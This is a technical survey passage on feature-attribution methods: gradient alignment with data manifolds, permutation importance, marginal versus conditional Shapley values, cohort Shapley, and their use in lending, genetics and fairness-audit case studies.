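Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much of an unmanipulated model's explanation lies in the tangent space. They propose that explanations are more "structured and explanatory" the more they align with that space.

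Bordt and colleagues used autoencoders to obtain a manifold. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image to $k$ numbers and then rebuilds the image with a second half called the decoder. The decoder's possible outputs form a surface of at most $k$ dimensions, and the decoder's derivatives give the tangent space at each image. For the MNIST32 dataset, the researchers generated new 32-by-32-pixel digits from 10 numbers each, so they knew the manifold exactly. They also enlarged these digits to 256 by 256 pixels. For handwritten letters and digits, CIFAR10, chest X-rays and retinal photographs, they passed real images through an autoencoder and used the rebuilt versions as the dataset.

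They then trained a classifier on each dataset and computed the fraction of each explanation $E$ that lies in the tangent space, $\|P E\| / \|E\|$. The square of this fraction is the tangent space's share of the explanation's squared length. Even a random vector has an expected fraction of about $\sqrt{k/d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. The table shows the mean fractions for MNIST32.

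| Explanation, MNIST32 | Fraction in tangent space | Fraction squared |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector | 0.10 | 1% |
| Gradient | 0.31 | 10% |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 0.40 | 16% |
| Gradient after adversarial training | 0.68 | 46% |

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs. It improved the gradient's alignment with the manifold in every comparison, but about half of the gradient's squared length remained off the manifold.

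Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and the gradient multiplied by the input had higher fractions than the plain gradient on all six datasets, although no method was always best. Enlarging the MNIST32 digits lowered every method's fraction without changing the underlying manifold, so fractions from different datasets aren't directly comparable.

Bordt and colleagues report that all methods beat the random baseline everywhere, but the X-ray result is doubtful. They give the X-ray baseline as 0.20, but the dimensions they state (7,168 numbers for 57,344 pixels) give 0.35. Their X-ray plot covers fractions from 0.15 to 0.40, so many of the explanations may be no better aligned than random vectors.

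Training changes how well the gradient aligns with the data manifold. On MNIST32, alignment started at the random level, rose quickly and then declined as the classifier fitted the labels more closely. Bordt and colleagues prove that high accuracy doesn't guarantee alignment. They construct a closed curve that runs parallel to the first coordinate axis for half its length and perpendicular to it for the rest. The class depends only on the first coordinate, and a classifier with no errors has a gradient that always points along that axis. The gradient is therefore tangent to the curve at about half the data points and perpendicular to it at the others.

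### What alignment does and doesn't establish

A method can give a high fraction and still fail the requirement, because the fraction describes one explanation and the requirement compares two models. The gradient of $\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$ lies entirely along the lender's line, so its fraction is 1. The model $k$ agrees with that model on every applicant, but its gradient is almost entirely perpendicular to the line.

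Bordt and colleagues regard alignment with the tangent space as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. A random vector from that space aligns perfectly and looks structured, but it does not depend on the model. They therefore also require explanations to pass other checks, such as whether randomizing the network's weights changes the explanation.

Their user study has the same limitation. In 600 comparisons on MNIST32, participants picked the tangent part of an explanation as more structured 580 times and never picked the perpendicular part. They also preferred the better-aligned of two complete explanations by 315 to 143. But the participants judged only how the pictures looked, and they might have rated random tangent vectors highly too. When Bordt and colleagues published a shorter version in 2023, they replaced "structured and explanatory" in the hypothesis with "perceptually-aligned",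 which fits this evidence better.

### Why robust models have clearer gradients

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, tried to explain why adversarially trained classifiers have gradients in which people can recognize objects. They compare how much the output changes under perpendicular noise with how much it changes under noise in all directions. For very small noise $u$, the change is approximately $\nabla f \cdot u$. If the noise has the same variance in every direction, then

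$$\frac{\text{mean squared change, perpendicular noise}}{\text{mean squared change, all noise}} = \frac{\|\nabla f - P\nabla f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}.$$

The right-hand side is the perpendicular share of the gradient's squared length, which is ½ for the lender's model $f$ and 0.998 for $k$. A model is therefore insensitive to small off-manifold noise exactly when its gradient lies near the tangent space.

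Robust training doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of direction, but Srinivas and colleagues suggest that it affects them differently because the model must also stay accurate. Suppose the developer penalizes the size of the gradient. Shrinking the tangent part changes predictions on real images and eventually causes errors, while shrinking the perpendicular part leaves predictions on the data unchanged. For the lender, such a penalty selects $\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$. The penalty makes the model's gradient easier to interpret but doesn't fix the explanation method, which would still treat $f$, $g$ and $k$ differently.

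Srinivas and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR10 fit this account. With little robust training, classifiers were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to noise along the manifold. As robust training increased, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell first, while sensitivity along the manifold stayed roughly constant. With even more robust training, both sensitivities fell, and so did accuracy. The gradients looked most like natural image structure at the intermediate stage. The researchers measured this resemblance by comparing the gradients with the output of an image-generating model, because the gradients of an ideal classifier weren't available. They acknowledge that this is only an approximation and that they have no rigorous proof that robust training produces the effect.

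They also argue that a gradient people can recognize should highlight only the part of an image that distinguishes the classes, such as a bird and not the sky behind it. The tangent space of the data is too large because it also includes realistic changes to the sky. They prove that the gradient of an ideal classifier highlights only the distinguishing part. But the data don't define an ideal classifier off the manifold, so they had to assume a particular kind of noise around the images for its gradient to exist.

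Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, offer an explanation of sparse saliency maps that doesn't involve a manifold. They study two-layer networks and a training method that closely approximates adversarial training and limits how much each pixel may change. As the data and the network grow and that limit shrinks, the result approaches an optimal classifier with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of its gradient's entries. Such penalties push many entries to zero, which produces a cleaner map. Their theorem assumes that data can occur everywhere in the input region, so a clean map isn't by itself evidence that a gradient follows a manifold.

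The two accounts could both be right. Bordt and colleagues, like Srinivas and colleagues, limited the overall length of the harmful change instead of the change to each pixel. Under that limit, the penalty in the theorem applies to the gradient's ordinary length, which doesn't favour zeros in the same way.

### Salient structure and what the model learned

A structured map can also reflect the image more than the model. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of a dataset with 4,800 pictures of each. In the first, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a translucent watermark, so it was a clue to the answer. In the second, half of each class had the watermark, so it was uninformative. The third had no watermarks.

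The first group of networks relied on the watermark. Their probability of ranking a random dog above a random cat was 0.92 on similar test data but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was uninformative. If attributions reflected what a network had learned, the watermark should have been much more prominent in this group's explanations.

Clark and colleagues tested five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. In all three groups, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. Across the methods, the watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained at most 3%. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge-detection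 filter, which doesn't use the network.

Reversing the brightness code, so that dark pixels had high values, left the pictures looking the same but lowered the watermark's importance for some methods. One of these was a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that, as Anders and colleagues note, amounts to multiplying the gradient by the input in common networks. This suggests another interpretation of the measurements by Bordt and colleagues. Multiplying by the input sets the explanation to zero on a digit's black background, where realistic digits hardly vary, so it may improve alignment without adding any information about the model.

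The study used one network architecture, and the training data did explain 8% to 31% of the variation when Clark and colleagues included the networks that had never seen a watermark. Even so, data-manifold symmetry can't detect the main failure. The first two groups of networks disagree about realistic images, so the symmetry allows their explanations to differ but doesn't require it, and an edge filter satisfies it perfectly.

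### The manifold is an estimate

Researchers don't know the tangent space, or even its dimension, unless they generate the images themselves. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight methods to MNIST images of the digit 1. Seven gave dimensions between about 8 and 15, and the eighth gave 85. For these 784-pixel images, the expected fraction for a random vector would be 0.10 at 8 dimensions and 0.33 at 85, so a measured fraction of 0.31 could be three times the random level or slightly below it. *PCAE* (2026) found that ordinary autoencoders substantially overestimate the dimension, especially for photographs of faces.

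An estimated tangent space that is too large includes some off-manifold directions, so projected explanations can again differ between models that agree on the data. One that is too small preserves the symmetry if it is correctly oriented, but it discards real information.

Even if an estimated tangent space has the right dimension, its orientation may be wrong. In a test on a curve in the plane, *GeoEdit* (2026) found that tangents estimated from nearby samples were closer to the true tangents than those computed from a generative network's derivatives. Small errors in orientation can have large effects. If an analyst's estimate of the lender's data line is off by one degree, the length of the projected gradient changes by less than 2% for $f$ but by 37% for $k$.

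The perpendicular part can also be useful. In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) found that removing it inside trained language models discards information that helps researchers interpret the models' internal activations.

With real images, a large perpendicular part may also mean that the autoencoder has failed to reproduce some detail. If it blurs away a faint shadow on a chest X-ray, a gradient that highlights the shadow will count as mostly off-manifold, and projection will remove the shadow from the explanation. Bordt and colleagues trained their X-ray classifier on the rebuilt images, which had already lost such details, so we can't tell from their measurements how often this would happen with the originals.

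## Computing explanations from realistic inputs only, and what it costs

Projecting gradients onto a tangent space suits images, whose pixels share a scale. For tabular data, researchers more often change how a method replaces feature values, so that it queries the model only on records that could exist. To do this, they need to know how the features depend on each other, which usually means fitting a second model. Errors in that model can affect the explanation.

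### Shuffling one column

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, scores a feature for a whole dataset instead of for one prediction. The analyst shuffles only the feature's column and measures how much the model's error rises. Like marginal filling-in, shuffling breaks the links between that feature and the others. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, describe a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

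For a linear model fitted by least squares, they show that the expected rise in total squared error from shuffling feature $j$ is

$$2\beta_j^2 \sum_i (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j)^2 .$$

The lender's three models make identical errors on real applicants, but by this formula the first column is 121 times as important in $k$ as in $f$.

Hooker and Mentch also tested what happens when flexible models learn from correlated data. Their outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features each had a weight of 1, and only $x_1$ and $x_2$ were correlated, at 0.9. Across 50 simulated datasets of 2,000 rows, random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above the other three features with a weight of 1, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear regression gave the correct order, and all three kinds of model did so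 when the features were independent.

A smaller simulation explains the forests' result. The outcome depended only on $x_1$, but $x_2$ was correlated with $x_1$. There are no training rows near points with high $x_1$ and low $x_2$, so each tree's prediction there averages outcomes from one end of the data or the other, depending on which feature it split on. The forest's output in that empty region therefore varies with $x_2$, and shuffling $x_2$ raises the error. The neural networks' outputs there varied widely from one training run to the next. Nobody had tampered with these models, so ordinary training is enough to distort an importance score. The score is wrong about the process that generated the data, which Hooker and Mentch take as the truth, but it correctly reflects the forest's response to $x_2$ in the empty region.

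Hooker and Mentch considered two remedies. The analyst can redraw the feature from its distribution given the other features, or shuffle or delete the column and train a new model. In the simulations, several versions of these remedies ranked the features similarly, and all of them gave correlated features lower scores because each can substitute for the other. For the lender, redrawing $x_1$ given $x_2$ returns the original value, so both columns score zero under $f$, $g$ and $k$. This meets the requirement, but an analyst who deleted every column that scored zero would have nothing left to predict from. Hooker and Mentch recommend also removing features in pairs.

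The choice also matters on real data. When Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features, temperature ranked high under ordinary shuffling but low when they retrained the forest after shuffling. Retraining measures how well the learning procedure predicts without a feature, rather than how one particular model uses it. When they revised the paper with Zhou in 2021, they put the need to train another model in the subtitle: "variable importance requires at least one more model". In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) also reject unrestricted shuffling and propose alternatives, including a conditional version of the same score.

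### Estimating what the missing features would be

Conditional Shapley values need the same ingredient for every subset of known features. Aas and colleagues adapted the standard SHAP approximation, Kernel SHAP, to draw missing features in three ways:

- The *Gaussian* estimator assumes that the features jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution. Their means and covariances then determine the distribution of the missing features given the known ones.
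- The *copula* estimator keeps each feature's own observed distribution and assumes a Gaussian form only for the dependence. It converts each value to its rank and the rank to a point on a bell curve, does the Gaussian calculation there and converts the results back.
- The *empirical* estimator borrows missing values from recorded rows, giving more weight to rows that resemble the explained case on the known features.

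The empirical estimator can still create off-manifold inputs, because it keeps the explained case's known values and takes the missing ones from a neighbour. For the lender's applicant at (2, 2), a neighbour at (1.9, 1.9) produces the input (2, 1.9), where $k$ returns 3 instead of about 2.

Frye and colleagues' first estimator for data with many features is a generative model built on a variational autoencoder, which compresses a complete row to a few hidden numbers. They train a second encoder to guess those hidden numbers from only the known features. To compute $v(S)$, the analyst feeds the known features to this second encoder, samples several sets of hidden numbers, decodes each into a plausible row, runs $f$ on these rows and averages the outputs.

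Their other estimator skips the generation of rows. It trains a network $u$ to predict the model's output from an incomplete row, in which a special value marks the missing features. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - u(X_S))^2\big],$$

with the subsets $S$ drawn as often as the Shapley formula uses them. The best possible prediction under squared error is the conditional average, so a perfectly trained $u$ equals the conditional value function.

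The two estimators fail differently. The generative model can produce a row slightly off the manifold, and the explanation then depends on $f$'s output there, as in the earlier calculation where a misjudged correlation gave $k$ attributions of (3.1, −1.1). The direct estimator uses $f$'s outputs only on real rows. If two models agree on those rows, their training targets are identical, and with the same random seed so are their explanations, although a poorly trained $u$ can make both wrong.

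Frye and colleagues scored each method by the mean squared difference between the model's output for a held-out row and the method's estimate of $v(S)$ from part of that row.

| Dataset | Marginal filling-in | Generative model | Direct estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

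No method can score zero, because part of a row doesn't determine the output. The drug data have only ten yes-or-no features, so Frye and colleagues could calculate the best achievable score, 0.0436, from exact matches. The generative model closed about half the gap between marginal filling-in and that optimum, and the direct estimator closed nearly all of it. For the other datasets, nobody knows how much error remains. Exact conditional values minimize this score by definition, so the table shows how well each method approximates them, not whether they are the right explanation.

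The direct estimator also needed about a tenth as many runs of the model to reach the same precision. But the analyst must train a new estimator for every model, whereas one generative model serves all models trained on the same data. Taufiq and colleagues consider training such a network even harder than training the original model. Their method, ManifoldShap, needs only a classifier that separates realistic inputs from unrealistic ones.

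### Using only recorded cases

Cohort Shapley, which Mase, Owen and Seiler proposed in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, needs no second model. To compute $v(S)$, the analyst finds everyone in the data who resembles the person being explained on the features in $S$ and averages the model's predictions for them. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) notes that this group, or cohort, is never empty because it always includes the person being explained. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (2021) describes the method as concealing a feature's value instead of replacing it.

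Suppose a file contains four drivers, aged 20, 22, 45 and 60, with 2, 3, 25 and 40 years' experience and premiums of 900, 850, 400 and 350. The average premium is 625. If "similar" means within five years, the 20-year-old's cohort is the first two drivers, whether the analyst fixes age, experience or both. Their average premium is 875, which is 250 above the overall average, so age and experience get 125 each.

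This calculation never runs the model on a new input. It therefore gives the same explanation for any two models that agree on the recorded rows, and identical columns always get equal credit. An analyst can also replace the predictions with recorded outcomes, and then the result describes the data rather than a model.

The drawback comes from having to define similarity. In the example, the 20-year-old's premium is 275 above average, but the attributions sum to only 250 because the method explains the cohort's average instead of the individual prediction. Requiring exact matches would fix the total but leave only the 20-year-old in every cohort, so both features would get 137.5 regardless of how the model used them. Mase, Owen and Seiler acknowledge that choosing a similarity measure may be a burden, and that cohort Shapley and baseline methods address different problems.

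*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse, November 2026) uses recorded cases to choose a path for Integrated Gradients. The paper studies a network that predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 genetic variants. Each person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of a variant, and the network converts each count to a learned vector. A straight line between two people's counts would pass through fractional counts, for which the network has no vector, so the path has to run between the vectors.

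The method links each person in the training data to the five people with the most similar genotypes. It then finds the shortest route through these links from a healthy person to the patient and accumulates gradients along each step. At any variant where the healthy person and the patient match, everyone between them on the route must match them too. If no such route exists, the method uses a straight line instead. Routes averaged about four steps. Gradients were much steadier along these routes than along a straight line, and the two resulting rankings of variants had a correlation of only 0.41.

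To test the rankings, Niwarthana and colleagues removed the top-ranked variants first and measured how quickly the prediction fell, using a score where lower is better. When they changed variants one at a time, which favours rival methods, the cohort path and SHAP with real genotypes as its background both scored 0.39, while ordinary Integrated Gradients scored 0.48. They held out a tenth of the 217 people in the dataset for testing.

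They also planted 30 causal variants in simulated people with realistic genomes and measured how well each method recovered them, on a scale where chance is 0.018 and perfect recovery is 1. With 2,000 people and interacting variants, the cohort path scored 0.57 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.31. With 200 people, close to the size of the real dataset, the scores were 0.19 and 0.11. Niwarthana and colleagues therefore treat their Parkinson's rankings as weak evidence about individual variants. When the variants' effects were additive, the two methods scored almost the same.

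The cohort path does not meet the requirement, because the steps between its waypoints leave the data. The waypoints are real people, but even nearest neighbours differed at 198 variants on average. The method also assigns zero attribution to variants the network ignores, and its attributions sum to the difference in predictions between the patient and the healthy person. The lender's example proved that no method with both of these properties can meet the requirement.

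### What Frye and colleagues found

Frye and colleagues argue against marginal filling-in mainly through experiments. The cleanest one uses simulated data for which they knew the exact conditional distributions, so estimation error did not affect the results. They generated 10,000 records with 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value that was either 0 or 1. In the 1% of records that were outliers, the first five features followed the opposite value. An outlier detector identified every outlier. They counted an explanation as correct if it gave those five features the five largest attributions.

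Marginal Shapley values failed this test for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while conditional values failed far less often. The detector arguably worked correctly off the manifold, although Frye and colleagues attribute the failures to uncontrolled model behaviour there. Mixing a record of zeros with a record of ones creates a genuine outlier, and the detector flags it. Marginal filling-in therefore compares the original outlier with other outliers it creates, so even a flawless detector would get poor explanations.

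The census experiment concerned hidden dependence on a sensitive attribute. Frye and colleagues retrained the network to ignore sex by penalizing any change in output when they switched that entry, which left accuracy unchanged. The marginal credit for sex disappeared, but the conditional explanations of the original and retrained networks remained similar, as data-manifold symmetry requires.

On the drug data, they explained a random forest that predicted whether someone had used LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They also trained 1,024 forests, one for each subset of the ten features, and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results matched the conditional values of the original forest. Frye and colleagues show that this happens because, for a perfect model, the conditional value function is the probability of the outcome given the known features. Conditional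 values therefore identify predictive features, but the closer a model is to perfect, the less they reveal about anything peculiar to that model.

For handwritten digits, conditional explanations showed recognizable pen strokes, while marginal ones were fainter and scattered. When missing pixels were filled in marginally, the network made sensible predictions only if most of the original pixels remained, so small subsets of pixels contributed little. Frye and colleagues judged the pictures by eye. The direct estimator had learned which pixels go together in digits, so the stroke-like pictures are weaker evidence than the outlier experiment.

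Frye and colleagues also averaged attributions over a dataset to find each feature's share of a model's accuracy. Their abalone classifier used seven closely related measurements of size and weight. Marginal values gave one feature a large negative share, as if it harmed the model, while conditional values gave every feature a positive share.

### When the data change and the model does not

Because conditional values take missing features from the data, they can change while the model stays fixed. Taufiq and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no features, coded as 1 and 0. Each is 1 for half the population, and they match with probability $p$. The model is $f = x_1$. For a person with both features equal to 1, the conditional attributions are

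$$\phi_1 = \tfrac34 - \tfrac{p}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{p}{2} - \tfrac14 .$$

If the features are unrelated ($p = 0.5$), the attributions are (0.5, 0). At $p = 0.9$ they are (0.3, 0.2), and at $p = 0.1$ they are (0.7, −0.2). The person, the model and the prediction are the same each time, and the model never uses $x_2$. Marginal values stay at (0.5, 0), although they would change if the first feature became more or less common.

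Taufiq and colleagues call such explanations misleading, and they are for someone who wants to know what the model uses. But the information that $x_2$ carries about the prediction does change with $p$. Most of this effect comes from conditional Shapley values, which give an unused feature more credit than the requirement demands. Unless $p$ is 0 or 1, all four combinations of the features occur in the population, so the models $x_1$ and $x_2$ are distinguishable and the requirement allows $x_2$ to get zero credit.

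### How certain the estimates are

Most conditional estimators give no margin of error. In September 2026, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* introduced confidence intervals for a dataset-wide score, which measures how much knowing a feature helps to predict the model's output. The method fits a copula to one part of the data to estimate the dependence between features, then computes the scores on another part. In simulations with 500 rows and independent features, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 91% to 96% of the time.

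The intervals did worse when features were closely related. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, coverage fell to 73% and 68%. More data made the problem worse. In a separate run, coverage for one of the pair fell from 76% with 500 rows to 46% with 2,000, because the calculated margin of error kept shrinking while the estimate's actual variation hardly changed. The estimate was still right on average. Coverage also fell, to 80% and 88%, when the copula had the wrong form for the two dependent features. The paper recommends a single score for a group of features whose correlation is about 0.9 or higher. Conditional and marginal explanations differ most for such features, so the intervals are least reliable when the choice between the two explanations matters most.

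Another simulation used the model $2x_1 + x_3$, with a correlation of 0.8 between $x_1$ and an unused feature, $x_2$. The conditional score for $x_2$ was significantly above zero in all 60 repetitions, while the marginal score was significantly above zero in only 5%. A significant conditional score therefore doesn't show that a model uses a feature. All eight features were significant in each of the paper's two real datasets, one on concrete strength and the other on Californian house prices, as one would also expect if some features were only correlated with those the model used.

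### What the standard software computes

Most users never make this choice deliberately. TreeSHAP, the part of the shap package for tree-based models, offers two value functions, and neither guarantees that an explanation depends only on the model's behavior on realistic inputs. The marginal one, the default in recent releases, runs the trees on records that combine feature values from different data points. The path-dependent one follows both branches whenever a tree splits on a missing feature and weights them by how many training rows went each way.

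On the drug data, Frye and colleagues found that the path-dependent option's results roughly tracked the marginal values, although the option may look conditional because it uses the training data. The lender's duplicated columns show why it can't meet the requirement. Suppose two trees return the same score for every applicant, but one splits only on the first column and the other only on the second. The path-dependent option gives no credit to whichever column a tree doesn't use, so it explains the two trees differently. Mase and colleagues note that Kernel SHAP, which works with any model, assumes independent features.

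Analysts can compute conditional values with shapr, an R and Python package that implements many of the estimators. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, shapr doesn't supply confidence intervals with established coverage. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, so that readers can see the assumptions behind the numbers.

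## Which explanation serves a task: case studies and human judgements

A checklist can show which value function a study used, but it doesn't settle which one an analyst should choose. Sarpong and Commey describe conflicting advice. Janzing and colleagues recommend marginal values for almost every use, while Aas and colleagues prefer conditional values for risk management. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. They recommend marginal values for learning how a particular model behaves and conditional values for using a model to learn about the world. They think most people who ask for an explanation want to know how the model behaves.

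### How a linear model's credit spreads

For a linear model, averaging the output over a missing feature's possible values is the same as plugging in that feature's average. The conditional calculation therefore needs only the expected value of each missing feature given the known ones. Chen and colleagues assume that the features jointly follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$. If the matrix $R$ holds the coefficients from a linear regression of the missing features on the known ones, then

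$$\mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S} \mid X_S = x_S] = R\,(x_S - \mu_S) + \mu_{\bar S}.$$

This is linear in the known values, so each attribution is also a linear function of the input. An exact calculation has to cover every subset of features, but the analyst does it only once and can then explain any number of predictions with little extra computation.

Their simulated example uses the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1), and each feature has mean 0 and variance 1. With independent features, both methods give (1, 2, 3). If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have correlation $\rho$ and $x_1$ is unrelated to them, the conditional attributions are

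$$\phi_1 = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = 2 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}, \qquad \phi_3 = 3 - \tfrac{\rho}{2}.$$

At $\rho = 0.9$ the conditional values are (1, 2.45, 2.55), so $x_2$ and $x_3$ look almost equally important even though $x_3$'s coefficient is 50% larger. The marginal values stay at (1, 2, 3). When Chen and colleagues estimated the conditional values from a sample of subsets, the estimates took longer to converge at higher correlations.

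Chen and colleagues fitted their mortality model to a US health survey of 25,535 people. Adding body mass index, which the model did not use, to the features being explained lowered the conditional importance of the features the model did use. Giving credit to an unused feature can expose a proxy, but they acknowledge that a plain correlation analysis can too.

### Loan decisions

The first case study used loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default, then imagined applicants who wanted to lower their predicted risk. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and reset up to ten of them, one at a time, to the population average. They measured success by how far this lowered the log odds of default, which a logistic regression computes as a weighted sum of the features. The log odds fell far more when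 features were ranked by marginal values than by conditional values.

This result was almost guaranteed. In a linear model, resetting feature $i$ to its mean lowers the output by $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is exactly its marginal attribution. Resetting the features with the largest marginal values first therefore lowers the output at least as much as any other ranking at every step. The experiment measures only how much worse the conditional ranking does on real lending data.

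The guarantee fails for nonlinear models. Suppose the predicted risk is $x_1^2 + x_2$, where the features are independent, $x_1$ is equally likely to be −2, 0 or 2, and $x_2$ has mean 0. At (2, 2), the marginal attributions are 4/3 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. But resetting $x_1$ to its mean lowers the risk by 4, while resetting $x_2$ lowers it by only 2, so an applicant who follows the attributions would first change the feature that lowers the risk less. Conditional values lead to the same error, because the two methods agree when features are independent.

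The test also assumes that applicants can reset any feature without changing the others, but one of the features was age, which nobody can change.

When applicants can change one entry at a time, the case study counts against data-manifold symmetry itself as well as conditional Shapley values. Applicants can't use an explanation that meets this requirement to work out which column to change, as the example of the lender's duplicated columns showed.

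US credit rules also favour explanations that are true to the model. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule on credit denials requires lenders to give reasons that accurately describe "the factors actually considered or scored", and says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. If a lender chose four reasons by their conditional Shapley values, a feature the model never used could displace one it did use. The rule concerns which factors a lender may name, not how large their attributions are, so it supports the dummy axiom more directly than it supports marginal Shapley values.

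### Finding the genes behind a drug response

For the second case study, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 genes' activity plus noise, so they knew which genes affected the response. They then trained a Lasso, a linear model with a penalty on the absolute size of its coefficients. A Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest.

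They ranked the genes by the average size of their attributions across patients. Up to each position, the ranking from conditional values contained more of the 40 genes than the ranking from marginal values, and both contained more than a random order.

Unlike the loan test, this one could have favoured either marginal or conditional values. If the Lasso keeps only the non-causal gene from a correlated pair, marginal values give the causal gene no credit, while conditional values give it a share. But if the Lasso keeps the causal gene, conditional values give some of its credit to a non-causal one. Since the causal genes were a random 4% of the total, most of the genes correlated with them were non-causal, yet sharing credit still helped overall.

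But the researchers also got the benefit without conditional values. They replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, whose added penalty on squared coefficients spreads weight across correlated genes. Marginal values found more of the 40 genes with this model than with the Lasso, and Chen and colleagues judged the two solutions about equally effective. Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the Elastic Net took seconds. For the lender, a squared penalty also gives a model whose marginal attributions at (2, 2) equal the conditional ones, (1, 1). Only people who control the training can use this solution, since an outside auditor has to explain the model that the lender uses.

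Both case studies used linear models, and the simulated drug response was a sum, so they give little support to the claim for other kinds of model. Chen and colleagues left those to future work. *Uncovering expression signatures of synergistic drug response* (Janizek, Dincer and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up on the same disease, explained an ensemble of models instead of one. Its code includes benchmarks for finding the right features and uses neural networks and XGBoost, a tree-based method. Using an ensemble, like using an Elastic Net, changes the model being explained, not the value function. Better nonlinear evidence for the "true to the data" side comes from Frye and colleagues' random forest for drug use, where the conditional values matched how much accuracy each feature added.

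Chen and colleagues also suggest avoiding the choice by rewriting a model in terms of independent underlying factors, so that the two methods agree. For the lender, though, this has the same drawback as grouping the two columns, because the explanation no longer distinguishes them.

### Detecting unequal treatment

Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, used both kinds of Shapley value for the same task. They say a model treats two groups equally if its attributions have the same distribution in both. Comparing only predictions can miss unequal treatment, because a model may favour a group through one feature and penalize it through another, so that the two effects cancel.

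Mougan and colleagues' test trains a second classifier, the inspector, to guess a person's group from the attributions. The inspector's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 means it does no better than chance. They compared marginal and conditional inputs on four prediction tasks from US census data, with "White" and "Other" as the two groups.

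| Prediction task | AUC with marginal values | AUC with conditional values |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.736438 | 0.736439 |
| Employment | 0.747923 | 0.747923 |
| Same address a year earlier | 0.690734 | 0.690735 |
| Travel time to work | 0.790512 | 0.790512 |

They call the differences negligible, but the set-up made a difference unlikely because the model and the inspector were both linear. With the Gaussian formula above, both kinds of attribution are linear functions of the inputs, so a linear inspector can usually convert one into the other without losing information.

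The inspector's coefficients raise a further doubt, because for the income task they agree to within 0.00002 between the two calculations, apart from one reversed sign that looks like a misprint. If the calculations had returned different attributions, the inspector would normally have needed different coefficients. The attributions were therefore probably almost the same, in which case the experiment hardly tested the choice between the calculations. Ferrara's (2026) thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, reprints the same tables, so it isn't a replication.

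The choice between marginal and conditional attributions can reverse the verdict when a model ignores a feature. Suppose the model returns $x_1$, which has the same distribution in both groups, and ignores $x_2$, which has a correlation of 0.85 with $x_1$ but tends to be higher in one group. If both features have mean 0 and variance 1, the marginal attributions are $(x_1, 0)$, and the inspector can only guess the group. The conditional attributions are $(x_1 - 0.425x_2,\; 0.425x_2)$, and the second helps the inspector identify the group. With conditional attributions, the inspector would therefore find unequal treatment by a model whose scores are unrelated to group membership.

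An auditor can't avoid this problem by looking only at the protected feature's own attribution. Mougan and colleagues give an example in which $x_1$ is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, the protected feature is $x_2 = x_1^2$, and the model depends only on $x_1$. If the model returns $x_1$ itself, people with $x_2 = 4$ score −2 or 2, and people with $x_2 = 1$ score −1 or 1, so the scores depend on the protected feature. Yet marginal values give $x_2$ zero credit because the model never uses it, and conditional values do so because the average score is 0 at either value of $x_2$. Conditional values can expose a proxy, but a value of zero doesn't show that the scores are independent of the protected feature.

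### Explaining predictions without the model

*ExplainerPFN* is a neural network for analysts who have only a file of inputs and predictions. To train it, its developers generated artificial datasets from random causal graphs, trained a small network on each, and computed SHAP values by running that network. ExplainerPFN learned to predict those values from the inputs and predictions alone. Given a new file, it returns roughly the average attribution expected across models and datasets like those in its training.

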